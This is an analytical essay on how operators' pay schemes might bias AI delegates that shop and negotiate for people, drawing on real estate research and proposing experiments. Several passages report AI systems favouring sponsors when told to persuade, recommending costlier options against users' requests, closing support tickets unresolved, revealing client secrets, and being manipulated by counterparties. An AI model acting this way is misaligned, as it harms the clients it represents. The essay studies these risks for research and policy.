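Repeat business can reward an agent for doing what the customer wants. As Levitt and Syverson describe it, Hubbard found that car emissions inspectors in California tended to pass cars, even though they could have earned money repairing those that failed. Drivers rewarded lenient inspectors by coming back. But a driver knows right away whether the car passed, and returns for another test much sooner than a homeowner sells another house.

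Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham (2020) studied 10.4 million transactions from 2001 to 2014, recorded by 60 listing services, and found that experienced agents are more likely to sell a house and sell it faster. Agents may learn with practice, or those who can't sell houses may leave the business. Clients can see whether and how fast their houses sell, but these results are not evidence about whether agents advise them to wait for a better offer.

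Many agents also have little reputation to protect. In the Massachusetts data, the median agent completed one transaction a year, and at least a quarter of agents were in their first year. Agents don't seem to charge more as their reputation grows, since Barwick and Wong found almost no relationship between experience and commission rates. A good reputation can still bring more clients. The busiest agents have the most to lose from a bad one, but they also have the least time for each house.

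The evidence on whether reputation gets clients better prices is mixed. The premium on agents' own houses suggests that reputation doesn't fully protect clients. But agents who became partners in their firms seemed to treat clients' houses like their own, and Las Vegas landlords, many of them repeat clients, lost very little. No study seems to have tested directly whether agents get better prices for clients who are likely to refer others. Reputation probably helps most when clients sell often and can easily check the price, unlike people selling the family home.

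## What the argument predicts for AI delegates paid per deal

A real estate agent on the usual commission hurries a sale because another week of work costs them a lot compared with their 1.5 percent share of any increase in the price. An AI delegate, meaning an AI system that searches, negotiates or transacts for a person, can keep answering buyers for another week at almost no cost. Whether it would also hurry clients depends largely on how its operator, the company that runs it, earns money.

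In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI delegates to spread first in markets where people already hire human agents, such as real estate. They point out that computing power, not time, limits how much a delegate can bargain, so it can start earlier, negotiate with many people at once and hold out longer. One of their examples is a delegate that begins negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

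### The house example with a cheap delegate

In the stopping rule, how long the decision-maker waits depends on c/s, their weekly cost of waiting divided by the share of the price they keep. Suppose an operator earns the usual 1.5 percent and its delegate costs $2 a week to run. The operator's c/s is $133, compared with $532 for the owner and $13,333 for a human agent with weekly costs of $200. The table uses the same weekly offers as before, spread evenly between $280,000 and $320,000. The last column compares what the client keeps with what they would keep if they decided for themselves, both after a 6 percent total commission and $500 a week in waiting costs.

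| Whose interest decides | Lowest offer accepted | Average price | Average wait | Client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $313,500 | $316,700 | 6.1 weeks | None |
| Human agent, 1.5 percent | $287,300 | $303,700 | 1.2 weeks | $9,800 |
| AI operator, 1.5 percent | $316,700 | $318,400 | 12.2 weeks | $1,500 |
| AI operator, 1.5 percent, with a 2 percent weekly risk of losing the client | $297,700 | $308,900 | 1.8 weeks | $5,200 |
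| AI operator, per-deal fee | Any offer | $300,000 | 1 week | $13,200 |

When there is no risk of losing the client, the same 1.5 percent commission that leads a human agent to sell too soon leads a very cheap delegate to wait too long. The operator does best if the delegate waits about 12 weeks, twice as long as the owner wants. The extra weeks raise the sale price by about $1,600 but cost the owner about $3,100, and the operator gains only about $12 from them.

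These numbers are only an illustration, and a small added cost would remove the operator's excess patience. The operator and the owner would want the same reservation price if each week of waiting cost the operator about $8. Interest could make up most of the difference, since receiving a $4,750 commission one week later costs over $6 at 7 percent a year. So could a 0.13 percent weekly risk that the client gives up or switches to a competitor. If that risk were 2 percent a week, the operator would want to sell much sooner than the owner. Owners often withdraw their listings, so an operator paid a percentage would probably still be somewhat hasty, but less so than a human agent.

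### A fee for each completed deal

Like a human agent, an operator paid per deal does best when its AI delegate takes the first acceptable offer, if running the delegate costs anything or there is any risk that the client will leave or the offer will lapse. Changing only the pay scheme can therefore turn a delegate that waits twice as long as the owner wants into one that hardly waits at all.

The client decides what counts as "acceptable", so a client could protect themselves by setting a minimum price. If the owner in the example sets it at $313,500, a delegate that takes the first offer above the minimum does what the owner would do. Setting it $5,000 too low costs the owner about $1,000. Setting it $5,000 too high costs about $7,900, because the house then takes six months to sell on average. An owner who doesn't know the market will probably ask the delegate for a figure, and the operator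 would prefer a low one.

Pay can also change how well a delegate learns what the client wants. *How Much Should A Conversational Recommender System Converse?* (Kumar, Manshadi and Tumu, 2026) models a shopping system that can ask questions before it recommends a product. More questions improve the match but take up the user's time. A platform that aims only to maximize purchases does best by recommending the same mainstream product to everyone after few or no questions, even when some users would benefit a lot from a more unusual product.

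If the platform earns a commission and sellers can change their prices, the platform again profits from asking more questions. Better matches let sellers charge more, which raises the commission, but the higher prices can leave users worse off. A percentage is a poor way to pay a delegate that buys for a client because the operator earns more when the price is higher, though it may reduce the haste.

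### How a fee can affect a model that earns nothing

The model itself isn't paid, and Shahidi and colleagues note that AI systems, unlike human agents, get no benefit from money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system with no interests of its own can still fail the person it works for, partly because nobody can write down a client's goals completely. For example, an AI told to resolve support tickets quickly might close them without solving the problem.

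A fee can affect the client only through the operator's decisions about training, instructions, product design and which model to deploy. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) suggest treating an AI system as if it maximized payment minus cost, though they acknowledge that this partly conflates the system with its provider. Their main evidence is a decline in the performance of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code on complex tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and to setting the default effort level to medium.

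Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret these changes as raising the provider's profit at users' expense. That is possible, but the changes were also meant to make the tool respond faster, so they are weak evidence of motive. They do show that a company can make a model do less work just by changing a setting.

An operator might also train a model by rewarding it for each deal it closes in simulated negotiations, which could affect its behavior for longer than the fee does. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare training rewards to incomplete contracts. No reward covers every situation, so developers can't be sure what a model has learned to pursue. A model that learned to close deals quickly might keep doing so even after the operator changed its fee.

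Instructions can bring an intermediary's interests into an AI delegate's decisions more directly. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) describes a client who hires a wealth manager, who then instructs an AI system. In the paper's simulation, the system maximizes a weighted combination of the client's and the manager's interests, within legal limits and the client's mandate.

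In six of eight cases, the system chose a higher tier of service than was best for the client. This cost clients between 1,178 and 2,264 euros and gained the manager between 3,062 and 10,381 euros. The cases were invented and the results depend on the chosen weights, so they don't measure what real managers do. But they show how a client can lose even when the AI follows its instructions perfectly.

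Experiments with shopping systems also suggest that instructions and design matter more than whether there is a fee. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), mentioning the platform's incentive did not change choices, but asking a targeted question did. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), placing sponsored products first had little effect, but instructing the model to persuade people had a larger one.

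Even a completely honest delegate can be part of a product designed around the operator's profits. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a market with three products of high, middle and low quality. A platform carries two of them and earns a commission on their sales. It can offer an AI that shows each shopper the two best products for them, or one that picks the best product for the shopper to approve. Both AIs consider all three products, and neither favors the two that earn the platform a commission.

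The platform's interest affects only which version of the AI it builds and which products it carries. Among the AI versions, the platform generally does best with the one that picks a single product, while carrying the high- and middle-quality products. This choice can leave shoppers better or worse off than the platform's best choice without AI, because sellers change their prices in response.

The version that shows two products can also hurt some shoppers, even when it ranks the products correctly and prices fall. Shoppers in the model pay too much attention to whatever stands out. When the best product appears next to a close rival, its higher price can stand out more than its higher quality, and some shoppers switch to the worse product. Guo and colleagues therefore warn against judging such a system only by whether it ranks products accurately.

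The operator also chooses the model. Suppose a better model costs $50 more per house sale and raises the expected price by $2,000. The client would pay for it, but an operator on 1.5 percent would earn only $30 more, so it would use the cheaper one. It would switch if its share were above 2.5 percent. An operator on a per-deal fee would switch only if the better model closed more deals or closed them sooner.

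Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyze this choice in general. In their model, the client sees the quality of the work but not which model produced it or how much computing it used. As the operator's share rises, the operator spends more on computing, and at some point it may switch abruptly to the better model. They fitted the theory to results from open-weight models on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Simulated clients and operators that learned by trial and error ended up close to the predicted choices. But those tests have known answers, whereas a seller can't easily tell how good a price is.

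Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen recommend paying for results. They argue that paying by the amount of text rewards wordiness and that a subscription rewards cutting costs. In one experiment, the client pays 47 cents for a short answer that passes a quality check and 3 cents for a long answer, which isn't checked. This contract gives the operator a reason to use the best of three models, and leaves the client 14 percent better off than the best simpler contract would.

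Paying for results works only if the result paid for is what the client wants. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also cite advice from Amazon to pay an AI recruiter a fixed amount for each successful hire. That is a per-deal fee, so unless "successful" depends on how the person later does in the job, the operator gains most if the client hires the first acceptable candidate. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026) finds such pricing mainly in customer service and warns of pressure to game what counts as an outcome.

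### Why the harm could be smaller than with human agents

A client can cheaply get a second opinion from another AI system. In the earlier example of advice about a single offer, a good second opinion could be worth up to $2,500 to a client whose delegate earns a per-deal fee. It would be worth less if the second system lacked information about local buyers, or ran on the same model and made the same mistakes.

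The client could also use a delegate that doesn't depend on the platform where the deal takes place. Shahidi and colleagues call this a "bring-your-own" agent, and they call one provided by the platform a "bowling-shoe" agent. They expect bring-your-own agents to serve the user's interests better and bowling-shoe agents to have better data and access. But if the operator of an independent agent is paid only when a deal closes, it still has an incentive to close the deal.

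Bad results should also be easier to detect, because one delegate can handle many deals. If prices vary as much as in the Chicago data, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2 percent price difference between two fees requires roughly 560 sales under each. A typical human agent would need more than 60 years to complete 560 sales, while a large operator might need only a day. But the operator holds the records and may not want to publish them, so clients would benefit only if they or a regulator could see the results.

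An auditor can read a delegate's instructions and rerun a negotiation with different ones, which nobody can do with a human agent's motives. Kurz and colleagues argue that writing the manager's interests into the instructions at least makes the trade-off visible to a reviewer. But Hadfield and Koh note that operators usually hide their instructions from users. *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, points out that users can't see whether a delegate got the best offer or has a reason to promote sponsored products. An audit of the instructions would also miss anything the model learned in training.

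AI delegates may also shirk less than human agents. Hadfield and Koh suggest that developers can design AI systems not to shirk, since they have no natural dislike of work. That would remove one of the two distortions in house sales, but only if the operator pays for enough computing.

### Why the harm could be larger

An AI delegate may have far more information than its client about prices and the other side. It may also have a great deal of information about the client. If it can read the client's email, for example, it might find that the client has to move by September, which would suggest how poor an offer they would accept.

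*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes a related problem, in which personal AI systems recommend more expensive options to users who seem wealthy, even when the user has asked them not to. This can happen without a fee or any intention to exploit the user, so any study of fees needs to compare delegates with and without a fee.

The client may also let the delegate accept offers without asking. Suppose accepting an offer would leave the client anywhere from $15,000 worse off to $5,000 better off than waiting, with every amount equally likely. A client who knew that the operator earned a per-deal fee would ignore the delegate's advice to accept and would wait instead. A delegate with the power to accept could take the offer anyway, costing the client $5,000 on average.

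Limits on that power would help. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that negotiate for a simulated client, sets one limit for what the system may accept without asking and another for what it must ask the client about. The owner in the house example could let the delegate accept anything above $313,500 and require it to ask about offers between $305,000 and $313,500. In the test, the client sometimes tightens the limits partway through, as a real client might after learning more.

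The same bias can affect millions of clients. Human agents differ, and a client can sometimes find a better one. But copies of one delegate tend to make the same mistakes, so the errors don't average out. A loss of $100 per deal would add up to $100 million over a million deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) makes the same point about companies that use AI to bargain with many suppliers, where both gains and systematic errors grow with the number of transactions. But a company can also correct an error in every copy at once, if it notices the error and has a reason to fix it.

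Widespread bias would also change how the people dealing with delegates behave. The house example assumes that buyers make the same offers whoever is selling. If buyers learned that a popular delegate accepts the first offer, they would offer less, and the client's loss could exceed the $13,200 in the table. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how sellers and platforms, without any agreement between them, can both profit from the consistent biases of shopping systems. A platform that profits this way has less reason to serve its users honestly.

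Hadfield and Koh point out that people often do better by bargaining through someone less desperate for a deal than they are. A per-deal fee instead gives the client a delegate who is more eager for a deal. But if the delegate is very cheap to run, an operator paid a percentage could be more useful in bargaining than the stopping rule suggests, because the delegate's patience might persuade buyers to raise their offers. If both sides use extremely stubborn delegates, though, they may lose deals that would have benefited both.

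Cheap second opinions are probably the best protection when the client makes the final decision. They do little for a client who lets the delegate accept offers without asking, and a per-deal fee also does the most damage in that case.

### Predictions to test

The argument predicts how quickly delegates accept offers and what prices they get, relative to a benchmark such as the best price a well-informed client could expect. Each row of the table gives a prediction for a delegate selling for a client, with everything else held equal.

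| Change by the operator | Time before accepting | Price relative to benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| From a percentage to a per-deal fee | Shorter | Lower |
| A higher percentage | Longer | Higher |
| A larger per-deal fee | Same | Same |
| A cheaper, less capable model | Unclear | Lower |
| A new fee, but the same model, instructions and design | Same | Same |

The third prediction is unusual enough to be a good test. Under a per-deal fee, taking the first acceptable offer is best for the operator whether the fee is $5 or $5,000. In practice, an operator might still work harder to close deals quickly when the fee is large, so a small effect of the fee's size wouldn't refute the argument.

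The last row separates the fee's effect on the operator from its effect on the model. If delegates with the same model, instructions and design behave differently under different fees, the argument about how fees work is wrong or incomplete. For example, if the fee were mentioned during a negotiation, the model might favor the operator without being instructed to.

Price and time to a deal can together help show what went wrong, as they do for human agents. Low prices with quick acceptance suggest the delegate puts too much weight on closing. Low prices after a normal wait suggest a weak model or too little computing power. The gap should be larger when clients can't check prices, and smaller when they get a second opinion.

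Researchers can run much better controlled tests of these predictions with software than with house sales. They can repeat the same simulated negotiation thousands of times, changing only the instructions or the model. Because they also choose the offers, they can calculate exactly what a client should have accepted. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses economic theory as a benchmark in this way to distinguish delegates that create value from those that lose it by delaying or by accepting bad deals.

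Simulations can't show which instructions operators use, so researchers also need evidence from real deals. They could compare the deals a delegate makes for clients with those it makes for its operator, as with agents' sales of clients' houses and their own. This comparison would have the same weakness, since the operator might buy and sell different things from its clients. A better test would randomly assign clients to different fees and let the operator adjust the delegate's instructions and design to each fee.

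Such a test should count the negotiations that end without a deal, like the unsold houses in the Dutch study, because a patient delegate may lose more deals. But the share of negotiations that end in a deal is a poor measure of success on its own, because a delegate that accepts every offer would get a perfect score.

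## How AI delegates are paid and how they bargain

The best-known AI delegates for consumers don't yet earn their operators a fee per deal. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can shop and pay on their users' behalf, and users get them free or for a monthly subscription. Meta also plans to charge businesses when Muse helps complete a sale. Some companies that use AI in customer service and home sales already charge only for a finished case or a closed deal.

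Experiments suggest that language models tend to give in too early when they bargain, and that they promote a sponsor's products heavily when instructed to. But no published experiment seems to compare the same delegate under different fees, so it is unclear how much sooner a per-deal fee would make a delegate settle.

### What operators charge shoppers and merchants

The table covers consumer delegates, a checkout service inside ChatGPT, a customer service system and two companies that use AI in home sales.

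| Service | What it does | Charge | Due only on success? | Rises with price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots (OpenAI) | Shops and does other online tasks | Part of subscriptions from $20 a month | No | No |
| Muse (Meta), now | Same | Free, or $20 or $100 a month | No | No |
| Muse, planned | Same | Fee from businesses for each sale | Yes | Not public |
| Instant Checkout (OpenAI), early 2026 | Sold products inside ChatGPT | 4% from Shopify merchants | Yes | Yes |
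| Fin (Intercom) | Answers customers and screens sales leads | $0.99 or $9.99 per outcome | Yes | No |
| Ridley Pro | Helps owners sell a house | $3,999 upfront | No | No |
| Ridley Pro Pay Later | Same | $5,999 at closing | Yes | No |
| Homa, in Texas | Acts for home buyers | About 1% of the price | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI added its personal agents, Dots, to its $20 subscription on December 2, 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Dots can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says every purchase requires a security check. The user sees the items and the total before approving, and OpenAI takes no cut for now, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026).

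OpenAI therefore earns the same whether a subscriber pays $200 for a pair of headphones, pays $180 or buys none. It has no particular reason to want a deal. It pays for the computing, which gives it a slight reason to end the search early, although subscribers who keep getting poor results may cancel.

OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely to AI delegates, within limits on spending, product categories or dates. A spending limit doesn't ensure a good price. With a limit of $250, a delegate could pay $240 for headphones that another store sells for $200.

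In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. Merchants paid "a small fee on completed purchases" (OpenAI, *Buy it in ChatGPT*, 2025). For merchants who used the online store service Shopify, the fee was 4 percent, according to *Shopify merchants to pay 4% fee for ChatGPT Checkout sales* (Oboh, 2026), which summarized a report in The Information. Google charged no extra fee for purchases through its chatbot, Gemini, according to The Keyword.

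OpenAI stated that the fee it earned from Instant Checkout didn't influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI said it did this for the user's experience. A quick checkout is convenient, but OpenAI also stood to earn the fee, so we can't tell from the ranking alone which motive mattered.

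In March 2026 OpenAI let merchants go back to their own checkouts. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the first version of Instant Checkout was not flexible enough.

Meta is moving toward such fees. More than 10 million people set up Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, in its first six weeks, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. They use it most often for shopping, and the average purchase is over $200. Muse can also negotiate for its users, as The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports.

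On October 21, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that Meta would charge businesses when Muse helped them complete a sale. According to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*, Zuckerberg wants Muse to earn money sooner than Meta's earlier products did, partly because it is expensive to run.

Meta has not announced the rate, which merchants will pay it or when it will start, according to *高管揭示Meta AI订阅变现新路*, 李's article about an interview with Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang. Wang said that Muse has no advertising and that Meta has no plans to add any.

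Suppose Meta charged merchants 4 percent, as OpenAI did. It would earn $8 on a $200 purchase. If Muse found the same item for $180 at another merchant that paid the fee, Meta would lose 80 cents. If the user bought from a merchant that didn't pay the fee, or decided not to buy, Meta would lose all $8. Meta would have ten times as much at stake in closing the sale with a paying merchant as in a 10 percent difference in price. Buyer's agents face much the same temptation to steer clients away from houses with low commissions.

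### Fees for finished tasks

When businesses pay for an AI delegate by results, much depends on how success is defined. Fin, a system from the software company Intercom, answers customer service questions for businesses. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* lists a charge of $0.99 for each "resolution", meaning that the customer asked for no more help after Fin's last answer.

A customer who gives up in frustration therefore counts as a success, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. An operator paid this way still keeps its fee when a customer gives up without complaining.

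The rules also favor answering over asking. If a customer leaves after Fin replies, Intercom earns $0.99 if the reply was an answer and nothing if it was a clarifying question. Kumar and colleagues modeled a similar problem, in which a shopping platform that maximizes purchases asks too few questions.

Intercom charges $9.99 for each sales prospect that Fin approves under the client's criteria and $0.99 for each one it rejects. If 300 of 1,000 prospects actually meet the criteria, the correct bill is $3,690. Wrongly approving another 100 would add $900, or 24 percent.

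Nothing suggests that Intercom does this, and it would be risky because the client writes the criteria and its salespeople would soon notice 100 useless calls. A homeowner has no similar way to tell whether a better offer would have come.

### Fees in home sales

Ridley, a company in Boulder, Colorado, sells software to people who want to sell a house without a conventional agent. According to Axios' *Boulder startup Ridley aims to revolutionize home sales with AI* (2025), Ridley uses AI to advise sellers on the asking price, taking account of upgrades and defects, and gives them access to the MLS through partner brokerages. The prices in the table come from *Ridley Real Estate Reviews 2026* (2026) by Beycome, a competitor that took them from Ridley's website in October 2026. Both plans include some optional help from human agents.

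Pro Pay Later is a per-deal fee, assuming that an owner whose house never sells owes nothing. An owner with a two-thirds chance of selling would then pay about the same on average whether they paid later or upfront, but Ridley's incentives would differ. If suggesting an asking price $12,000 lower raised the chance of a sale from 70 to 80 percent, Ridley would earn about $600 more on average from a Pay Later client and nothing more from a client who had paid upfront.

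Homa is a brokerage for buyers. When the seller offers a 3 percent commission, Homa keeps about 1 percent of the price and credits the rest to the buyer, according to Axios' *Homa brings AI-powered homebuying to Texas* (2026). On its first Texas sale, a $324,000 house in Austin, Homa's 1 percent comes to about $3,240. CBS News reported a flat fee of about $2,000 for Homa's buyers in Florida.

Under the percentage fee, Homa earns $100 more if the buyer pays $10,000 more, which gives it a very weak incentive to act against the buyer's interest. Under either fee, it earns far more by closing a purchase than it could by influencing the price. However, Homa's human employees negotiate the offers, so its results would be weak evidence of how AI bargains.

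People can also get advice on a sale from an ordinary chatbot, whose operator has no stake in it. Inman's *ChatGPT helps Florida seller skip agent, close in 5 days* (2026) describes an owner who sold this way. The real estate strategist Rob Hahn called it an ordinary sale by owner with a flat-fee MLS listing. Five days is very fast, and an owner in the earlier example would usually have held out much longer. But one sale can't show whether the owner accepted too little, and even if the price was too low, a fee for ChatGPT wasn't the reason.

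### Bargaining too softly without a fee

Even a delegate that earns no fee may accept a poor offer because of how its developer trained the model. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Qian and colleagues in which language models bargaining with people conceded on trades where a human would have held out. It also cites a 2024 study by Schneider and colleagues in which people could easily exploit models by persisting or writing messages designed to trick them.

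One reason may be that developers train models to be honest and useful to the person they are talking to. In a negotiation, that person is often on the other side. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that an honest and helpful reply can cost the client money. For example, if a buyer asks why the owner is selling, a helpful delegate might mention that the owner starts a new job in September.

*Loyal Agents* describes two failures that training should prevent. A delegate might reveal facts from which the other side can work out the client's private information. It might also trust the other side's claims over better evidence, such as by believing a buyer who insists that prices are collapsing, despite recent sales records. Either failure would lower the price, and someone who saw only the price couldn't distinguish it from the effect of a per-deal fee.

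These problems already matter in practice. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes Pine AI, which phones companies to negotiate its users' bills, and a Google service that calls small businesses to ask about prices. The person who answers can flatter the delegate, press it for information or invent a deadline. An invented deadline is especially dangerous for a delegate that already tends to settle early.

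### What bargaining tests measure

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* counts agreements and also checks whether a delegate fulfilled duties based on the law of agency. The delegate must never accept terms worse than the client's current limit, must stay within its authority and must keep the client's secrets. To count as a success, the delegate must reach an agreement when one within the client's limits is possible, and walk away when none is.

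If an acceptable deal is possible in 70 of 100 negotiations, a delegate that agrees to a deal every time has an agreement rate of 100 percent but breaks the client's limit at least 30 times. A delegate that always succeeds by the benchmark's standard has an agreement rate of only 70 percent.

A delegate can stay within the limit and still get a poor price, so the benchmark reports the client's gain separately. Most of the effect of a per-deal fee would probably appear in that measure.

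Other experiments let both sides use AI. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), one model buys real consumer products from another, and each can make decisions for the person it represents. This design can show which models get better prices, but a fair comparison has to test each buyer against the same sellers, since a buyer may pay too much because its own model is weak or because the seller's is strong.

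*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a larger market, in which delegates for invented consumers search for businesses, make inquiries, sometimes negotiate and then buy. It measures how much consumers gain and how vulnerable their delegates are to manipulation and bias. A delegate that buys from the first business to answer might be rushing to close the deal, as an agent on commission might, or it might just have searched badly. Showing it the same offers in a different order would help distinguish these explanations.

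*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, which uses a benchmark from economic theory, comes closest to testing whether a delegate waits long enough. But it gives the delegates a fixed goal, so it can measure how competently a model pursues that goal, but not how an operator's fee would change the goal.

### Instructions to favor a sponsor

A few experiments vary the commercial incentive by telling a model to promote certain products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, models told to persuade people used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books. They were 55 points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to the other books. They also wrote 29 to 67 more words about the sponsored ones, depending on the version of the instructions. When the sponsor got only better placement, the models described both kinds of book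 nearly the same way.

The models that tried to persuade rarely invented facts. Outright false claims were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books, so an auditor who looked only for false statements would have missed most of the difference. The models also sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality, using a disclosure meant to protect the buyer to help sell the book.

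Users may be able to protect themselves fairly easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Adding a request for a comparison table, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, to the user's message removed the sponsor's advantage in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. The paper describes regulation as more relevant to harmful products. The request helps only people who know to make it, and a delegate that shops unattended may never show them a comparison.

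Hidden instructions of this kind may conflict with the law. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that someone who acts for another person normally may not profit at that person's expense. In its example, a shopping delegate follows instructions to prefer certain sellers and so leaves out a lower price, which would mean it was working partly for its operator.

These experiments show that a model will follow an operator's instruction to favor a sponsor, but not that a fee leads operators to give such instructions. They also cover only the choice of product. An operator that earned the same fee from every seller would have no reason to favor one, but it would still want the client to stop looking and buy.

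### An experiment that varies only the fee

Running the same model under different fees would be the AI equivalent of comparing agents' own homes with their clients' homes. The model's ordinary habits would affect both sides of the comparison and largely cancel out.

Suppose an owner who waited the right length of time would get $316,700 for the house in the earlier example, while an AI delegate sells it for an average of $310,000 when its operator earns no fee and $304,000 when the operator earns a fee per deal. The model's habits then account for $6,700 of the shortfall, and the fee accounts for another $6,000. Someone who studied only the delegate whose operator earns a fee would wrongly blame the fee for all $12,700.

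The comparison could also miss a real effect if the model always takes the first offer even without a fee, because a fee then can't make it accept any sooner. Researchers should therefore first check that the model sometimes waits when there is no fee.

The fee has to reach the people who configure the delegate, since the model itself earns nothing. Researchers could recruit teams to act as operators, give them all the same model and randomly assign each team one of four kinds of pay:

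- the whole sale price, minus the full cost of waiting, as if the team owned the house
- 1.5 percent of the price
- a fixed fee for each completed sale
- a fixed fee paid in advance

The first group corresponds to agents selling their own homes. Each team would write the delegate's instructions, decide how much computing to pay for, and earn real money under its assigned fee. To keep average earnings similar across groups, the researchers could scale down both the price and the waiting costs in the first group's pay by the same factor, which would leave its best strategy unchanged.

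All the delegates would then sell the same simulated houses and face the same sequence of offers. This would remove the main weakness of the studies of agents' own homes, which is that those homes may be better than clients' homes, with newer kitchens, for example. The researchers would record the sale price, the time to sale, how often the delegate took the first offer, how often it broke the client's limit and what the client kept after all costs.

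Running the sales twice would be useful, once with delegates that can accept offers on their own and once with delegates that only advise human clients, who make the final decision. A fee might do great harm in the first version but little in the second, if clients learn to discount the delegates' advice.

Simulating enough sales would be easy. With the same range of offers as in the house example, about 2,100 sales under each fee would give an 80 percent chance of detecting even a $1,000 difference in the average price. The number of teams matters more, because even ten thousand sales by one team's delegate would reflect only that team's choices. The experiment would therefore need many teams for each fee.

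Paid volunteers may also behave differently from a company that has millions of users and a reputation to protect. Someone could check this in a real business by entering the same house under both of Ridley's plans and seeing whether the software suggests the same asking price. Comparing actual sales would be less reliable, because owners who doubt that their house will sell have more reason to choose Pay Later. Ridley could mostly avoid that problem by offering each new client only one of the two plans, chosen at random.

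Researchers could also test the effect of Meta's planned fee by giving Muse the same shopping requests every week, starting now, and recording which merchant it chooses, what it pays and how many alternatives it considers. If Muse shifts toward merchants who pay the fee, or stops searching sooner, after the fee is introduced, the fee is a likely cause.

Meta may well update the model around the same time, which would confuse the results. Sending the same requests to Dots would show whether shopping delegates in general had changed, as long as OpenAI still takes no cut. The researchers would also have to leave out stores that block AI delegates, as Amazon does, because a delegate that can't buy from the cheapest store will pay more whatever its operator earns.
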